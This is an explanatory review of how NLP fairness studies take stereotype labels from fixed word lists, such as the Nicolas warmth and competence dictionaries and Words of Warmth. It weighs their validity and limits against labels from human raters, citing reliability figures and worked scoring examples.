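# Stereotype labels from fixed word lists in NLP fairness evaluation: validity, annotator opinion and limits on use

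## How a word list becomes a stereotype label

A stereotype is a widely shared belief about what the members of a social group are like. The belief need not be hostile. Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, give the example that all women are nurturing, which sounds like praise but ties women to a role whether or not they want to fill it or are able to. Some definitions also include who holds the belief.

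Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) test language models for stereotypes because the models learn from huge collections of human-written text and pick up the beliefs expressed in it. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) note in *StereoSet* that GPT-2, a model from 2019, produced unpleasant stereotyped text when a prompt mentioned African Americans. The possible harms include distress among the people stereotyped and an unfair division of resources. Fraser and colleagues also include the loss of equal standing in society.

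A test that counts how often a model prefers the stereotypical sentence in a pair needs labels showing which sentence is stereotypical. For the StereoSet test, Nadeem and colleagues paid crowd workers in the United States to produce these labels. The workers received a target such as "receptionist" and wrote a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated association for it. Five other workers then sorted the associations into those classes, and the researchers kept an item only if at least three of the five agreed. About 83% of the items met this threshold.

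A word-score list (also called a lexicon or dictionary) is a fixed list that gives each word a number or a plus or minus sign on some dimension. A pre-computed label is a stereotype category that a researcher takes from an existing word-score list, with no new human judgement of the text under evaluation.

### Warmth and competence

The dimensions usually come from the Stereotype Content Model, a social psychology theory that Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) set out in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*. The theory starts from the idea that people who meet a stranger or an unfamiliar group want to know what the others intend and whether they can carry it out. Warmth is how well-intentioned people think a group is, and competence is how able they think it is to act on its intentions.

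The theory predicts that mixed stereotypes, which place a group high on one dimension and low on the other, are common, whereas earlier work had treated prejudice as uniform dislike. It also proposes that people see high-status groups as competent because of their status, and see groups they compete with as lacking warmth because of that perceived competition.

In the first of the main surveys, 73 students at the University of Massachusetts and 38 other adults, mostly students' friends and relatives, rated 23 groups from 1 to 5 on warmth traits, such as "sincere" and "tolerant", and competence traits, such as "confident" and "intelligent". The instructions were to rate each group as American society views it and to leave personal beliefs aside, so the ratings measured what respondents thought other people believe.

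*Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2008) maps the results of a later survey, which used a representative sample of US adults. A textbook chapter, W. W. Norton's *The Stereotype Content Model*, gives approximate coordinates. The table shows one group from each corner of the map and the emotion that the theory links to that corner.

| Warmth | Competence | Example group | Approximate ratings (warmth, competence) | Emotion |
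|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Middle-class people | 3.6, 3.8 | Admiration |
| High | Low | Elderly people | 3.9, 3.2 | Pity |
| Low | High | Rich people | 2.5, 4.0 | Envy |
| Low | Low | Welfare recipients | 2.7, 2.5 | Contempt |

"High" and "low" are relative to the other groups in the survey. Whites scored about 3.3 for warmth and fell into a colder cluster than Black professionals, who scored about 3.5, so a difference of about 0.2 points gave the two groups different labels. Later psychologists also divided warmth into sociability and morality (or trust), and competence into ability and assertiveness (or agency). Word lists often store these parts separately, and users merge them afterwards.

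In these surveys, respondents rated each group on a handful of trait words that the researchers had picked. The makers of a word-score list instead assign fixed scores to hundreds or thousands of words, and the user infers from the words in a text how it portrays a group.

### Where the scores come from

Pre-computed labels have four main sources, and people have made decisions in all of them.

The smallest lists consist of seed words, which researchers choose by hand to define one end of a dimension. For *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*, Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2021) gathered 341 seed words from published psychological work, supplying opposites where these were missing. They kept the direction, high or low, that the earlier literature had given each word. Because "warm" can describe a person or a radiator, they also selected the relevant senses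 of the words, keeping a sense when two of them agreed on it. The list therefore depends on the expert opinion of both the psychologists who devised the scales and the researchers who picked the senses.

Software can expand the seeds into a longer list. Nicolas and Bai used WordNet, a database that links English words to their synonyms and opposites, and ended with 14,449 words in 28 dictionaries. The expansion is automatic, but it starts from hand-picked word senses. The researchers also looked at the responses their first expansion had missed and added topics to cover them.

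Word embeddings offer another way to grow a list. An embedding represents a word as a long row of numbers, and words from similar contexts get similar numbers. Fraser and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the seeds at each end of each dimension, then used the averages as the poles of a scale on which they could place any word. Their best version gave the same sign as the WordNet list for about 85% of words. Both methods start from the same seeds, and the comparison doesn't test either against how people read the words. In *Words of Warmth*, Mohammad (2025) objects to automatic growth in general because closely related words can carry very different associations, as "skinny" and "slender" do.

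Mohammad's own list is of a different type, made from averaged crowd ratings. Annotators, the people who rate or label words or texts for a dataset, rated how strongly each of some 26,000 English words is associated with feeling trustworthy or sociable, on a scale from −3 to 3, and each word's score is the mean of its ratings. The scores draw on many human judgements, but the annotators saw each word on its own and were told to consider the predominant sense if it was ambiguous.

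Researchers chose the cutoffs that turn a word's mean rating into a category. In the published categories, a word is neutral if its mean is between −0.5 and 0.5, but an analysis of children's vocabulary in the same paper uses cutoffs of −1.5 and 1.5. A word with a mean of 1 is therefore slightly sociable under the first rule and neutral under the second.

Of the sources for stereotype labels, official statistics depend least on anyone's opinion about stereotypes. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) took the share of women in 40 occupations from US Department of Labor figures. Women made up 90% of nurses, so a sentence that refers to a nurse as "she" counts as pro-stereotypical and one that uses "he" as anti-stereotypical. The dividing line is 50%, so salespersons (48% women) count as male and editors (52%) as female, although probably few people hold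 a firm belief about the sex of an editor.

Headcounts describe employment, and the researchers assumed that they also match shared beliefs. They also chose the occupations and had people familiar with the project write the sentences. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of such tests, reports that nurses, salespersons and managers are much rarer in the resulting dataset, WinoBias, than in the US workforce.

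"Without human judgement" is therefore a matter of degree. What all four sources lack is a person who has read the text under evaluation.

### One sentence, step by step

A word list can score a sentence by giving +1 to words at the high end of a dimension and −1 to words at the low end. An invented example is "The nurses on this ward are kind but helpless." The appendix to *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) reprints some of the Nicolas seed words, which place "kind" at the high end of morality, a part of warmth, and "helpless" at the low end of agency, a part of competence.

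A program looks up all nine words. Suppose that it finds entries only for those two. For each dimension it adds the scores of the words it found and divides by their number:

warmth = (+1) / 1 = +1

competence = (−1) / 1 = −1

The method then applies cut-offs. For example, an average above 0.5 might count as high, one below −0.5 as low, and anything between as neutral. The resulting label here is high warmth and low competence, the same combination that elderly people have in the US survey.

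Small changes to the scoring rule or the sentence can change this result. If the program divides by all nine words in the sentence, as some scoring rules do, the averages shrink to +0.11 and −0.11 and both dimensions are labelled neutral. If the sentence calls the nurses "kind, helpless and stubborn", the competence score becomes (−1 + 1) / 2 = 0, because the expanded Nicolas list counts "stubborn" as a sign of agency.

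The label also describes only this sentence, not the usual view of nurses. Fraser and colleagues, following earlier surveys of the health professions, place nurses among the groups seen as both warm and competent. A plus or minus sign also does not show how much a dimension matters in how people think of a group, which psychologists call the dimension's representativeness. Nicolas and Bai point out that people rate doctors and nurses similarly high on both dimensions, but when people describe them spontaneously, warmth is more typical of nurses and competence of doctors.

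Negating the sentence gives "The nurses on this ward are not kind, but they are far from helpless." The program finds the same two words, computes the same averages and returns the same label. A human reader would take these nurses to be cold and capable, so the label is wrong on both dimensions.

Sarcasm also produces wrong scores. "How kind of the nurses to leave him on the floor all night" scores +1 for warmth because it contains "kind", although it criticises the nurses. In "The nurse was kind to the helpless patient", the −1 for competence comes from "helpless", which describes the patient rather than the nurse. A programmer can handle the simplest negations by flipping the sign of a word that follows "not", but a single word doesn't show whether it is sarcastic or whom it describes.

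Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026), in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, give the example of a real social media post that asks everyone who believes in a god to leave, then adds, "The meeting will now continue for the grown ups only." The annotation for religious people, the target of the post, is −3 for both sociability and competence. The post expresses contempt by implicitly comparing believers to children, and it contains no insulting adjective for a program to look up.

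Language models, which process the whole sentence, can also take sarcasm literally. They did so in pilot runs by Ayesh and colleagues, who added explanations of sarcasm and irony to the instructions. The researchers consider word lists suitable for finding trends across large collections of text, but think single sentences need more accurate methods. Their view deserves some weight because one of them, Mohammad, built such a list. Even for trends, the errors must be spread fairly evenly across groups. If people are sarcastic about one group more often than another, averaging over a million posts won't remove the resulting error.

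### What researchers do with the labels

The most direct use of a word list is to score what a model writes. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) applied the Nicolas dictionaries to words elicited about those groups. It merged sociability and morality into warmth, and agency and ability into competence. The merged categories covered 45% of the distinct words, so more than half counted towards neither.

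*A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias* (2025), which studies models that describe images, avoids such gaps by using embeddings. It places the embedding of each whole description on axes built from a set of warmth words and a set of competence words, so even a description with no word from either set gets a score.

Researchers also use labels to sort test items into stereotypical and anti-stereotypical. WinoBias tests coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. In a sentence like those in WinoBias, "The lawyer thanked the nurse because he had found the file", "he" refers to the nurse. The item is labelled anti-stereotypical because employment figures show that most nurses are women.

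A system passes if it does equally well on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical items. The three systems that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2018 scored an average of 21.1 points higher on the pro-stereotypical items in F1, an accuracy measure out of 100. A wrong label puts an item in the wrong group, which changes the measured gap even though the system's answers stay the same.

The third use is to train classifiers. Deas and McKeown had three small open-weight language models each write 274,830 messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict whether the user was warm or cold, competent or incompetent. They labelled each message with the list category of the trait word in the instruction, and four annotators checked a sample of the messages. The best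 probes reached F1 scores of 75 to 90 for warmth and 75 to 85 for competence.

A bias-evaluation model is a model or scoring program built to measure stereotypes in text or in another model. If it is trained on labels from a word list, it learns any mistakes in the list as correct, and someone who later uses the model may never see the list.

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on stereotype labels from fixed word lists. Some defend the lists because a published, validated list applies one standard to every text and can label more text than any panel of readers could. Others prefer human raters, arguing that a stereotype label is a claim about how people understand language, so people have to supply it. A third view is that words can't be labeled as a stereotype without their context, because the same words may express a shared belief about a group in one society but not elsewhere.

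## The case for fixed word lists

Psychologists have traditionally measured stereotypes in text through human coding, in which several judges read each text and rate how strongly it expresses a quality such as warmth. Nicolas and Bai object that this method is slow and expensive, increasingly so as the amount of text grows. They also object that judges vary between studies and laboratories, so a difference between two results may come from the judges and not from the texts. With a published word list, every study can use the same standard. Two teams that apply the list in the same way to the same text will get the same score, and a critic can look up which words produced it.

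Language models have strengthened the argument from scale, because they can write far more than anyone could read. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) collected over 57 million responses from six models describing synthetic images of people at work. They considered human annotation infeasible at that scale, and measured competence by counting words from the Nicolas dictionaries. At ten seconds per response, one person would need about 158,000 hours, or nearly 80 years of full-time work, to read every response once.

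The design of that study also suits a word list because the images came in sets whose images differed only in the person's apparent race, gender or physique. When researchers compare groups within a set, errors that occur equally often for every group cancel out, but errors that depend on the group remain.

A list can also spare people from reading some abusive text. Nicolas and Bai do not make this argument, but the image study gives a reason for it, because the models occasionally wrote highly offensive text about the people in the images. Some human reading is still needed, since Howard and colleagues had people check the output of their automatic toxicity scorer, and anyone who validates a list on real text needs readers too.

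Defenders also value the theory behind the lists. In *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model*, Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) object that most NLP research on bias has no theory of what bias is. The Stereotype Content Model supplies one, and links stereotypes to both emotions and behaviour. For example, it predicts that groups seen as cold and incompetent will often face active harm and neglect. A label from the model is therefore meant to indicate something about how people treat a group.

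### Building the Nicolas dictionaries

The 341 seed words cover seven dimensions: sociability, morality, ability, assertiveness, status, politics and religion. To see how well these words matched the way people talk about groups, Nicolas and Bai surveyed 201 people about 20 groups, including Asian, elderly and wealthy people. Each participant gave ten single-word answers for each of five groups. The seed words matched only 20.2% of the answers. The seed list included "thief", for instance, but not "robber".

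Expanding the dictionaries with WordNet filled many such gaps, and they then matched 77% of the same answers. The researchers had used these answers to choose extra topics, which could have inflated the figure, so they tested the dictionaries on a new sample of 251 people. This time 84% of the answers matched.

Coverage rose from 20% to over 80% because the dictionaries added both synonyms for the old topics and entirely new topics. An answer counts as covered if it appears in any of the 28 dictionaries, which deal with clothing, countries, body parts and health as well as warmth and competence. One small dictionary collects answers such as "I don't know". A program therefore can't necessarily label over 80% of answers for warmth or competence.

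In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5, Llama 3 and Mixtral for 50 characteristics that most Americans would associate with each of 1,366 terms for social groups. The full set of dictionaries covered 88% to 94% of the models' answers, depending on the model, while the warmth and competence dictionaries alone covered 54% to 63%.

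The dictionaries are also uneven. The morality dictionary has 1,865 low words and 477 high ones, so almost four times as many words can lower a text's morality score as can raise it. Nicolas and Bai attribute differences in the dictionaries' overall length mostly to how broad each topic is, but say biases in WordNet or the seed list may play a small part.

### Testing them against people

The first two checks compared words only with other words and did not involve anyone's opinion of a social group. Using word embeddings, Nicolas and Bai found that words in the same dictionary were more similar in meaning (0.177 on average) than words in different ones (0.097). They also compared their dictionaries with older ones by other researchers. Their warmth dictionary was most similar (0.57) to one for "communion", a related concept, but it was almost as similar to a dictionary of religious words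 (0.56).

In the next test, 251 new participants each described four groups in seven words or short phrases, giving society's view rather than their own. They then rated the same groups from 1 to 5 on items such as "friendly/sociable" and "competent/skilled". The researchers averaged the +1 and −1 scores of the listed words, counting words of unknown direction as 0.

The direction of the words predicted the ratings, with a coefficient of .36 for warmth and .30 for competence. It explained about 14% of the variance in warmth ratings and 12% in competence ratings. Morality words explained the most, at 18% of the variance in warmth. Religion words did not significantly predict ratings of how religious a group is, probably because few participants used any.

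These results show a modest link between the dictionaries and people's judgements. Averages over many people would probably fit better, because each data point was one person's view of one group, and a handful of words is a noisy summary of what someone thinks. But this was about the easiest task a word list will ever get. Participants described groups on request, mostly in single words, so the program didn't have to handle negation or sarcasm. The same person also supplied both the words and the rating.

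In a third study, 245 people rated how well six random words from a dictionary fitted each of twelve themes, on a scale from 1 to 6. Words from the ability dictionary scored 3.77 for ability and 2.73 for morality, and most other dictionaries showed the same pattern. The exceptions were sociability and assertiveness, whose words fitted "feelings/emotions" almost as well as their own theme. The instructions told participants to treat opposites such as morality and immorality as one theme, so the study supports the topic assigned to each word but not its label as high or low.

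In the last study, two coders read the whole text of 500 newspaper obituaries and rated the people described. The researchers compared the coders' average ratings with the dictionary scores. The table shows the results for the parts of warmth and competence. Its last column applies a standard correction for unreliable ratings, which divides the correlation by the square root of the coders' reliability.

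| Dimension | Reliability of the coders' average | Correlation with dictionary | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability | .46 | .34 | .50 |
| Morality | .33 | .26 | .45 |
| Ability | .51 | .39 | .55 |
| Assertiveness | .28 | .29 | .55 |

The table supports the case for lists because the dictionaries kept some validity in running text, and the coders' low reliability supports the complaint that human judges are an inconsistent standard. But even the corrected figures leave most of the variance unexplained. Obituaries also rarely criticise anyone, so the study had little chance to test the low end of each dimension.

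### What the makers warn against

Nicolas and Bai limit their claims to explicit descriptions of people. They expect the dictionaries to be useful for studying implied stereotypes and the writers of texts, but say these uses need their own validation. They also warn against using the dictionaries on a new kind of text without checking them first. For example, the morality dictionary contains "setup" because the word can mean a trick that incriminates an innocent person. In posts about computers, it would usually mean an arrangement of equipment, but a program would still count it as immoral.

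The dictionaries also treat membership as all or nothing. "Sociable" is a more typical sociability word than "extroverted", which also suggests assertiveness, but both count equally. Crowd-rated lists such as Mohammad's avoid this problem by giving each word a graded score.

For these reasons, Nicolas and Bai recommend combining the dictionaries with other methods, including human coders who know the subject. They argue for an inexpensive, shared instrument that people still check.

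### Turning a list into a scale

A fixed list provides no labels for words outside it. The projection method, which Fraser and colleagues adapted from a technique called POLAR, uses word embeddings to score the warmth and competence of those words.

For each dimension, the program subtracts the average embedding of the low words from that of the high words, which gives a direction *a*:

a = (average of high words) − (average of low words)

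To score a new word with embedding *x* on one dimension, the program calculates how far *x* extends along *a*:

score = (a · x) / (a · a)

The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The high words are "kind" (2, 0) and "friendly" (0, 2), with an average of (1, 1). The low words are "cruel" (−2, 0) and "hostile" (0, −2), with an average of (−1, −1). The direction is then (2, 2). If "helpful" is at (2, 1), its score is (4 + 2) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, so it counts as warm. If "ruthless" is at (−1, 0), its score is −2 / 8 = −0.25, so it counts as cold.

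With two or more dimensions, the program stacks the directions into a matrix and scores them together:

d = (aᵀ)⁻¹ x

Here *d* holds one score per dimension. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so the matrix isn't square and has no ordinary inverse. The program needs a pseudo-inverse, which finds the scores that come closest to rebuilding *x* from the chosen directions.

The method takes little computing time. Once the embeddings were loaded, the 2021 analysis took less than a minute on one ordinary processor. Its results depended on the choice of embeddings. Agreement with the expanded Nicolas list ranged from 73% to about 85% across the five sets that the researchers tried.

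They also ran a check that did not take its correct answers from the list. They took the words that StereoSet's crowd workers had written about 24 groups, projected the average for each group, and compared its position with earlier psychological surveys. About 67% of the groups fell in the expected quadrant. In one of the misses, the method placed Arabs in the competent half, although surveys had found that people see them as cold and incompetent. The researchers suspect that this happened because words such as "dangerous" and "violent" suggest an ability to carry out goals.

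Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2022) later developed a sentence-level version in *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text*. They put the seed adjectives into sentences such as "These people are always friendly and smart" and used embeddings of the whole sentence. This largely solved the simplest negations. When "never" replaced "always", the best models predicted the right direction about 96% of the time, compared with less than 10% for a model that averaged word embeddings.

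The researchers then compared the new version with plain word counting on StereoSet's full sentences. The new version put 82% of the groups in the quadrant that surveys predicted, compared with 45% for word counting. Word counting could not score about 60% of the sentences for warmth and 63% for competence, because they contained no listed word for that dimension. It also made errors with common words, such as giving a man who "looks like an evil scientist" a positive warmth score because "like" is on the sociability list.

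This is some of the best evidence in favour of word lists, because the expected answers came from surveys of people. But it supports using the lists to build a model that reads whole sentences, and counts against looking words up directly. The study's comparison with individual ratings is weaker evidence. The scores correlated at about .87 for warmth and .86 for competence with human ratings of 235 adjectives, but the raters were the paper's three authors and the adjectives came from the seed list.

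### Profiles of twelve models

In *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024) used projection to examine twelve open models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.2. These models give a word a different embedding in each sentence, so the researchers averaged each listed word's embeddings over up to five example sentences. A language model wrote the sentences under instructions to avoid names and gendered pronouns. The researchers then projected 100 names common among American women and 100 common among American men, placed in neutral sentences such as "This is Mary."

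Female names scored higher on warmth than male names in all twelve models, and male names scored higher on competence in ten. The exceptions were OLMo, where the difference in competence was not significant, and GPT-Neo, where female names scored higher on both. The overall pattern matches surveys of how people stereotype women and men. Results for words such as "aunt" and "uncle" were less clear, partly because the test included only nine such words for each gender.

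Schuster and colleagues say that people outside the field can easily understand a chart of warmth and competence. They add that the method doesn't need test questions, which a model may already have seen in training. They acknowledge that embeddings are far removed from what a model does in use, and that no general measure can replace tests of the actual task.

They checked their directions by projecting non-seed words from the expanded Nicolas list onto them and counting how often the sign of the score matched the list's label. Accuracy ranged from .66 to .83 for warmth and from .33 to .84 for competence. These figures measure agreement with the list, not with people, so a correct score counts as an error if the list mislabels the word. A model could also do well just by recognising synonyms and opposites of the seeds.

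The lower figures are also less impressive than they look, because 797 of the 1,201 additional words for warmth are low and 558 of the 831 for competence are high. A program that gave every word the more common label would score about .66 for warmth and .67 for competence, and GPT-2 and one version of Gemma scored the same. Using zero as the dividing line caused part of the problem, since some models put nearly all words on one side of it. When the researchers moved the line to the average score, GPT-Neo's accuracy rose from .66 to .76 for warmth and from .33 to .71 for competence. A positive or negative label can depend on where the researcher puts the line, as it does with simple word counts.

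### One pair of dimensions for every group

Projection needs only the warmth and competence words, whatever the group. Fraser and colleagues therefore consider their method suitable for any social group, citing evidence that the Stereotype Content Model holds across cultures and periods. This would considerably help research on groups that have received little attention, because nobody would have to write a new list for each one.

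Omrani and colleagues tested the idea on debiasing, which alters embeddings to weaken stereotyped associations, such as "nurse" being more closely linked to women than to men. The usual methods start with word pairs for one group, such as "father" and "mother" for gender. The researchers instead took 15 pairs for warmth, such as "sociable" and "unsociable", and 15 for competence, such as "able" and "unable", from the Nicolas dictionaries.

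A program uses the pairs to find a bias direction *v* and then removes it from the other words. In the simplest method, linear projection, the new embedding is

w′ = w − (w · v) v

where *v* has a length of one. The new embedding has nothing left along *v*. A more flexible method, partial projection, varies how much it removes, so that words which define a concept change less than words which only carry an association with it.

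The table gives the results for partial projection. The bias scores compare how closely a list of professions relates to each of two groups, such as men and women. A score of 1 is ideal and means the professions rank in the same order for both groups. The last column gives accuracy on a standard word analogy test, which shows how useful the embeddings remain.

| Word pairs used | Gender | Race | Age | Analogy accuracy |
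|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original embeddings) | .83 | .69 | .30 | .39 |
| Pairs for the group in question | .99 | .99 | .96 | .31 (gender pairs) |
| Pairs for all three at once | .99 | .99 | .99 | .25 |
| Warmth and competence pairs | .97 | .96 | .95 | .29 |

The general pairs did nearly as well as the group-specific ones, and did less damage than treating the embeddings for all three groups at once. Results were less favourable on a second measure, which counts how often the embeddings complete analogies about professions without bias. The gender score fell from .075 before treatment to .049 after debiasing with warmth and competence pairs, although the researchers advise against reading much into small differences on this measure. They tested only older English embeddings with one fixed entry per word, and note that stereotypes of the same group can vary between languages and cultures.

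Warmth and competence apply to every group, but they may miss much of what people believe about some groups. Nicolas and Caliskan found that ChatGPT's associations with heterosexual people were often about being "normal" or "average", and that many of its associations with poor people were about emotions. The model described men and women as similarly sociable, but brought up sociability more often for women. They recommend that audits include dimensions beyond warmth and competence and record how often each one comes up. Their use of the dictionaries to find these patterns still supports word lists, but the patterns are a reason not to reduce the lists to warmth and competence.

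### Use in 2025

Researchers were still using the lists in 2025. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* used the Nicolas dictionaries because the words that people and models volunteered were usually missing from the study's own lists. It describes the dictionaries as a psychological instrument with tested consistency and validity. The study also had people and models rate the groups directly, so it did not depend on the dictionaries alone.

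In October 2025, Deas and McKeown used the seed words but kept only adjectives in the four categories that belong to warmth and competence. *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, from May, used projection because positive and negative sentiment scores may not adequately capture the content of a description of someone.

This continued use supports the claim that the lists are cheap and convenient more than the claim that they provide a common standard. Researchers use them in different ways, such as selecting seed words, merging categories, counting words or projecting names onto directions built from the seeds. Scores from studies that used different methods can't be compared directly, even when the studies drew on the same dictionaries.

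## The case for asking human raters

Those who prefer human raters argue that if a stereotype is by definition a widely shared belief, then whether "helpless" makes someone sound incompetent depends on what speakers of the language think. A psychologist's scale or a database of synonyms can suggest an answer, but researchers need to ask speakers to confirm it.

In *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons*, Mohammad (2020) advises researchers to decide first whether they want correct answers or speakers' perceptions of the language. Trained experts are suited to the first aim, and a large number of ordinary speakers to the second. Mohammad's own lists serve the second aim, so their scores record perceptions and are not intended as correct answers.

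The wording of the question also matters. Annotators agreed more when Mohammad asked how speakers of the language perceive a word than when he asked which emotions the word evoked in them. The 2002 surveys behind the Stereotype Content Model likewise asked respondents for society's view rather than their own.

Researchers can ask people such questions about single words and store the answers for later use, or ask about the whole text they want to label.

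### Rating 26,000 words

To build the Words of Warmth list, Mohammad started with about 44,000 English words that already had scores from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). He dropped those between −0.2 and 0.2, which left 26,188. The list therefore consists mainly of words that are at least slightly positive or negative.

Annotators on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, completed the sentence "[word] is often associated with feeling…" by choosing one of seven options. On the trust questionnaire, the options ran from "very untrustworthy" (−3) to "very trustworthy" (3), with 0 for neither. The instructions defined trustworthiness to include honesty, fairness, reliability and morality. A separate questionnaire covered sociability, including generosity, helpfulness and tolerance.

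Mohammad requested nine ratings per word on each questionnaire, and three more for trust when extra funding arrived. After quality checks, an average of 7.9 sociability ratings and 11.4 trust ratings per word remained, about 505,000 in total. Hundreds of native English speakers took part, about 69% of them living in the United States.

As a quality check, about 2% of the items were control questions with answers set in advance. Half of these showed a correction when an annotator answered wrongly, and the other half did not. Mohammad discarded all ratings from any annotator whose accuracy fell below 80%. This removes people who click at random, but it could also remove some who honestly read the words differently. In that case, the control answers would account for part of the agreement in the final data.

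A word's trust or sociability score is the mean of its remaining ratings. Nobody rated warmth itself. Mohammad instead gives each word whichever of its two scores lies further from zero:

warmth = trust, if |trust| > |sociability|; otherwise warmth = sociability

"Uplifting" scores 3 for sociability and 0.67 for trust, so its warmth score is 3, the value further from zero. "Birdbrain" scores −1.71 for sociability and −2.62 for trust, so its warmth score is −2.62. The reasoning is that people can seem warm because they are honest or because they are friendly, without having to be both.

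The rule can hide a conflict between the two scores. "Epidemiologist" scores 2.36 for trust but −0.71 for sociability, and the rule classes it as moderately warm. Averaging the two scores would give about 0.83, or only slightly warm. The rule also leaves fewer words neutral, with 10.5% neutral for warmth compared with 38.6% for trust. Mohammad also publishes the separate scores, so users can combine them differently.

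The choice of cut-offs can change a word's label. "Fertileness", with a mean sociability score of exactly 1.00, is slightly sociable in the published categories but neutral under the wider cut-offs used in the paper's vocabulary analysis.

The list's competence scores come from an older list of ratings for dominance, which Mohammad treats as another name for competence. Dominance is narrower than competence as the 2002 surveys measured it, using traits such as "intelligent" and "confident".

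### Would another crowd give the same scores?

Mohammad tested the consistency of the ratings with split-half reliability. A program randomly split each word's ratings into two halves, averaged each half and correlated the two sets of averages, repeating the process 1,000 times. The mean correlation was .957 for trust, .969 for sociability and .974 for warmth, and a second version based on the words' rank order gave .943 to .965. The correlation would be about 0 for random answers and 1 for perfectly consistent ones. A new group of similar annotators would therefore probably put the words in almost the same order.

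Scores can be repeatable without being useful as stereotype labels. For sociability, "cardamom" scores 1.12, "grief" 2.00 and "bacteria" −2.11. Annotators may have associated cardamom with shared meals and grief with families gathering after a death. None of these words describes a member of a social group, but a program that averages the scores in a sentence about nurses fighting bacteria would give the nurses a lower warmth score because of the word "bacteria".

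### Rating whole sentences

Ayesh and colleagues asked people about the text itself. Their dataset, Warmth and Competence Sentences, contains 1,633 pairs of a sentence and its target, the person or group it is about. The seven targets are Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Barack Obama, women, religious people, atheists and climate change activists. Most sentences come from a 2016 collection of social media posts that earlier researchers had labelled as for or against a target. A post that mentions both Trump and Obama can appear twice, once with each as the target.

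Between four and seven people rated each pair on each dimension, and largely different people rated trust, sociability and competence. The 210 annotators rated, from −3 to 3, how much of the quality the sentence's author seemed to attribute to the target. The researchers told them to leave their own views aside. The researchers had also labelled 229 clear sentences in advance, and they reviewed and usually discarded the work of anyone who got more than 20% of these wrong.

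Annotators could separate the dimensions even in hostile posts. A post suggesting that Trump would be the American Hitler scored −3 for trust, −3 for sociability and +2 for competence. The annotation guidelines counted power as competence even when used for bad ends, and gave "hitman" as an example of a high-competence word.

The table gives the main results. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far individual annotators agree, after allowing for chance:

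alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the rows with three levels, the researchers grouped the scores into low, neutral and high.

| Measure | Trust | Sociability | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half reliability | .76 | .68 | .56 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | .60 | .50 | .30 |
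| Average agreement between two annotators, three levels | 62.8% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| Accuracy of the best model, seven levels | 43% | 46% | 36% |
| Accuracy of the best model, three levels | 86% | 83% | 74% |

All the annotators who rated a pair on a given dimension gave the same score in only 3% of cases. They all chose the same side (low, neutral or high) in about 27%.

Annotators agreed less about groups than about politicians. Alpha for trust was .67 for Trump and .61 for Clinton, but for women, religious people, atheists and activists, alpha was at most .41 on every dimension and sometimes below .30. The three politicians account for 70% of the pairs, so the overall figures overstate agreement on stereotypes, which are beliefs about groups. The results for some groups are also uncertain because the samples are small, with only 36 pairs about atheists.

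### How language models scored

Ayesh and colleagues tested six language models, giving each the same definitions the annotators had received. They also trained BERTweet, a much smaller model built for social media posts, on part of the dataset. On the seven-level scale, GPT-4o was the most accurate for trust and BERTweet for the other two dimensions. Even the best results were modest compared with always choosing the most common label, which would have been right 22% to 26% of the time. But most errors were small. GPT-4o came within one level of the human average for about nine in ten sentences on trust and sociability.

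With three levels, GPT-4o scored highest on trust, GPT-5.2 on sociability and BERTweet on competence. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the test, scored 49% on competence, compared with 63% for GPT-4o. The test doesn't cover the stronger models released since.

The best models matched the average label more often than two annotators matched each other. An average is easier to match than one person's opinion, so this doesn't make the models better judges than people. An answer marked wrong for a model may also be one that some of the annotators gave.

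Like a word list, one of the simpler baselines ignored word order and used only the frequencies of words in each post. Its predictions correlated with the human scores at .44 for trust, .43 for sociability and .35 for competence, compared with .77, .78 and .63 for BERTweet, which processes words in context. The baseline had to learn the value of each word from about 1,000 posts, so a good published list might do better. But the gap supports having people label whole sentences, since much of what they respond to is not in the individual words.

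### Reliable averages from people who disagree

An average can be very reliable even when the people behind it disagree. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, illustrate this with a well-known dataset for which 13 people rated how similar 353 pairs of words were. The reliability of a single rating was .59, but that of the 13-person average was .95. The Spearman–Brown formula links the two:

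R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here *r* is the reliability of one rating, *k* is the number of ratings in the average, and *R* is the reliability of that average. With 13 ratings, R = (13 × .59) / (1 + 12 × .59) = .95. The average is more reliable than a single rating because high and low ratings offset each other, even though the raters still disagree.

The competence ratings in the sentence dataset show how large this effect can be. Taking alpha as a rough estimate of the reliability of one rating gives *r* = .30. With 37 annotators in each half, the formula gives a split-half reliability of .94, about the same as for Words of Warmth, but any two of those annotators would still disagree as often as before. *Emotion Representation Mapping for Automatic Lexicon Construction (Mostly) Performs on Human Level* (2018) likewise notes that split-half correlations become very high when each half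 has enough people.

Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting the reliability of both the average rating and individual ratings. Words of Warmth reports only the reliability of the average.

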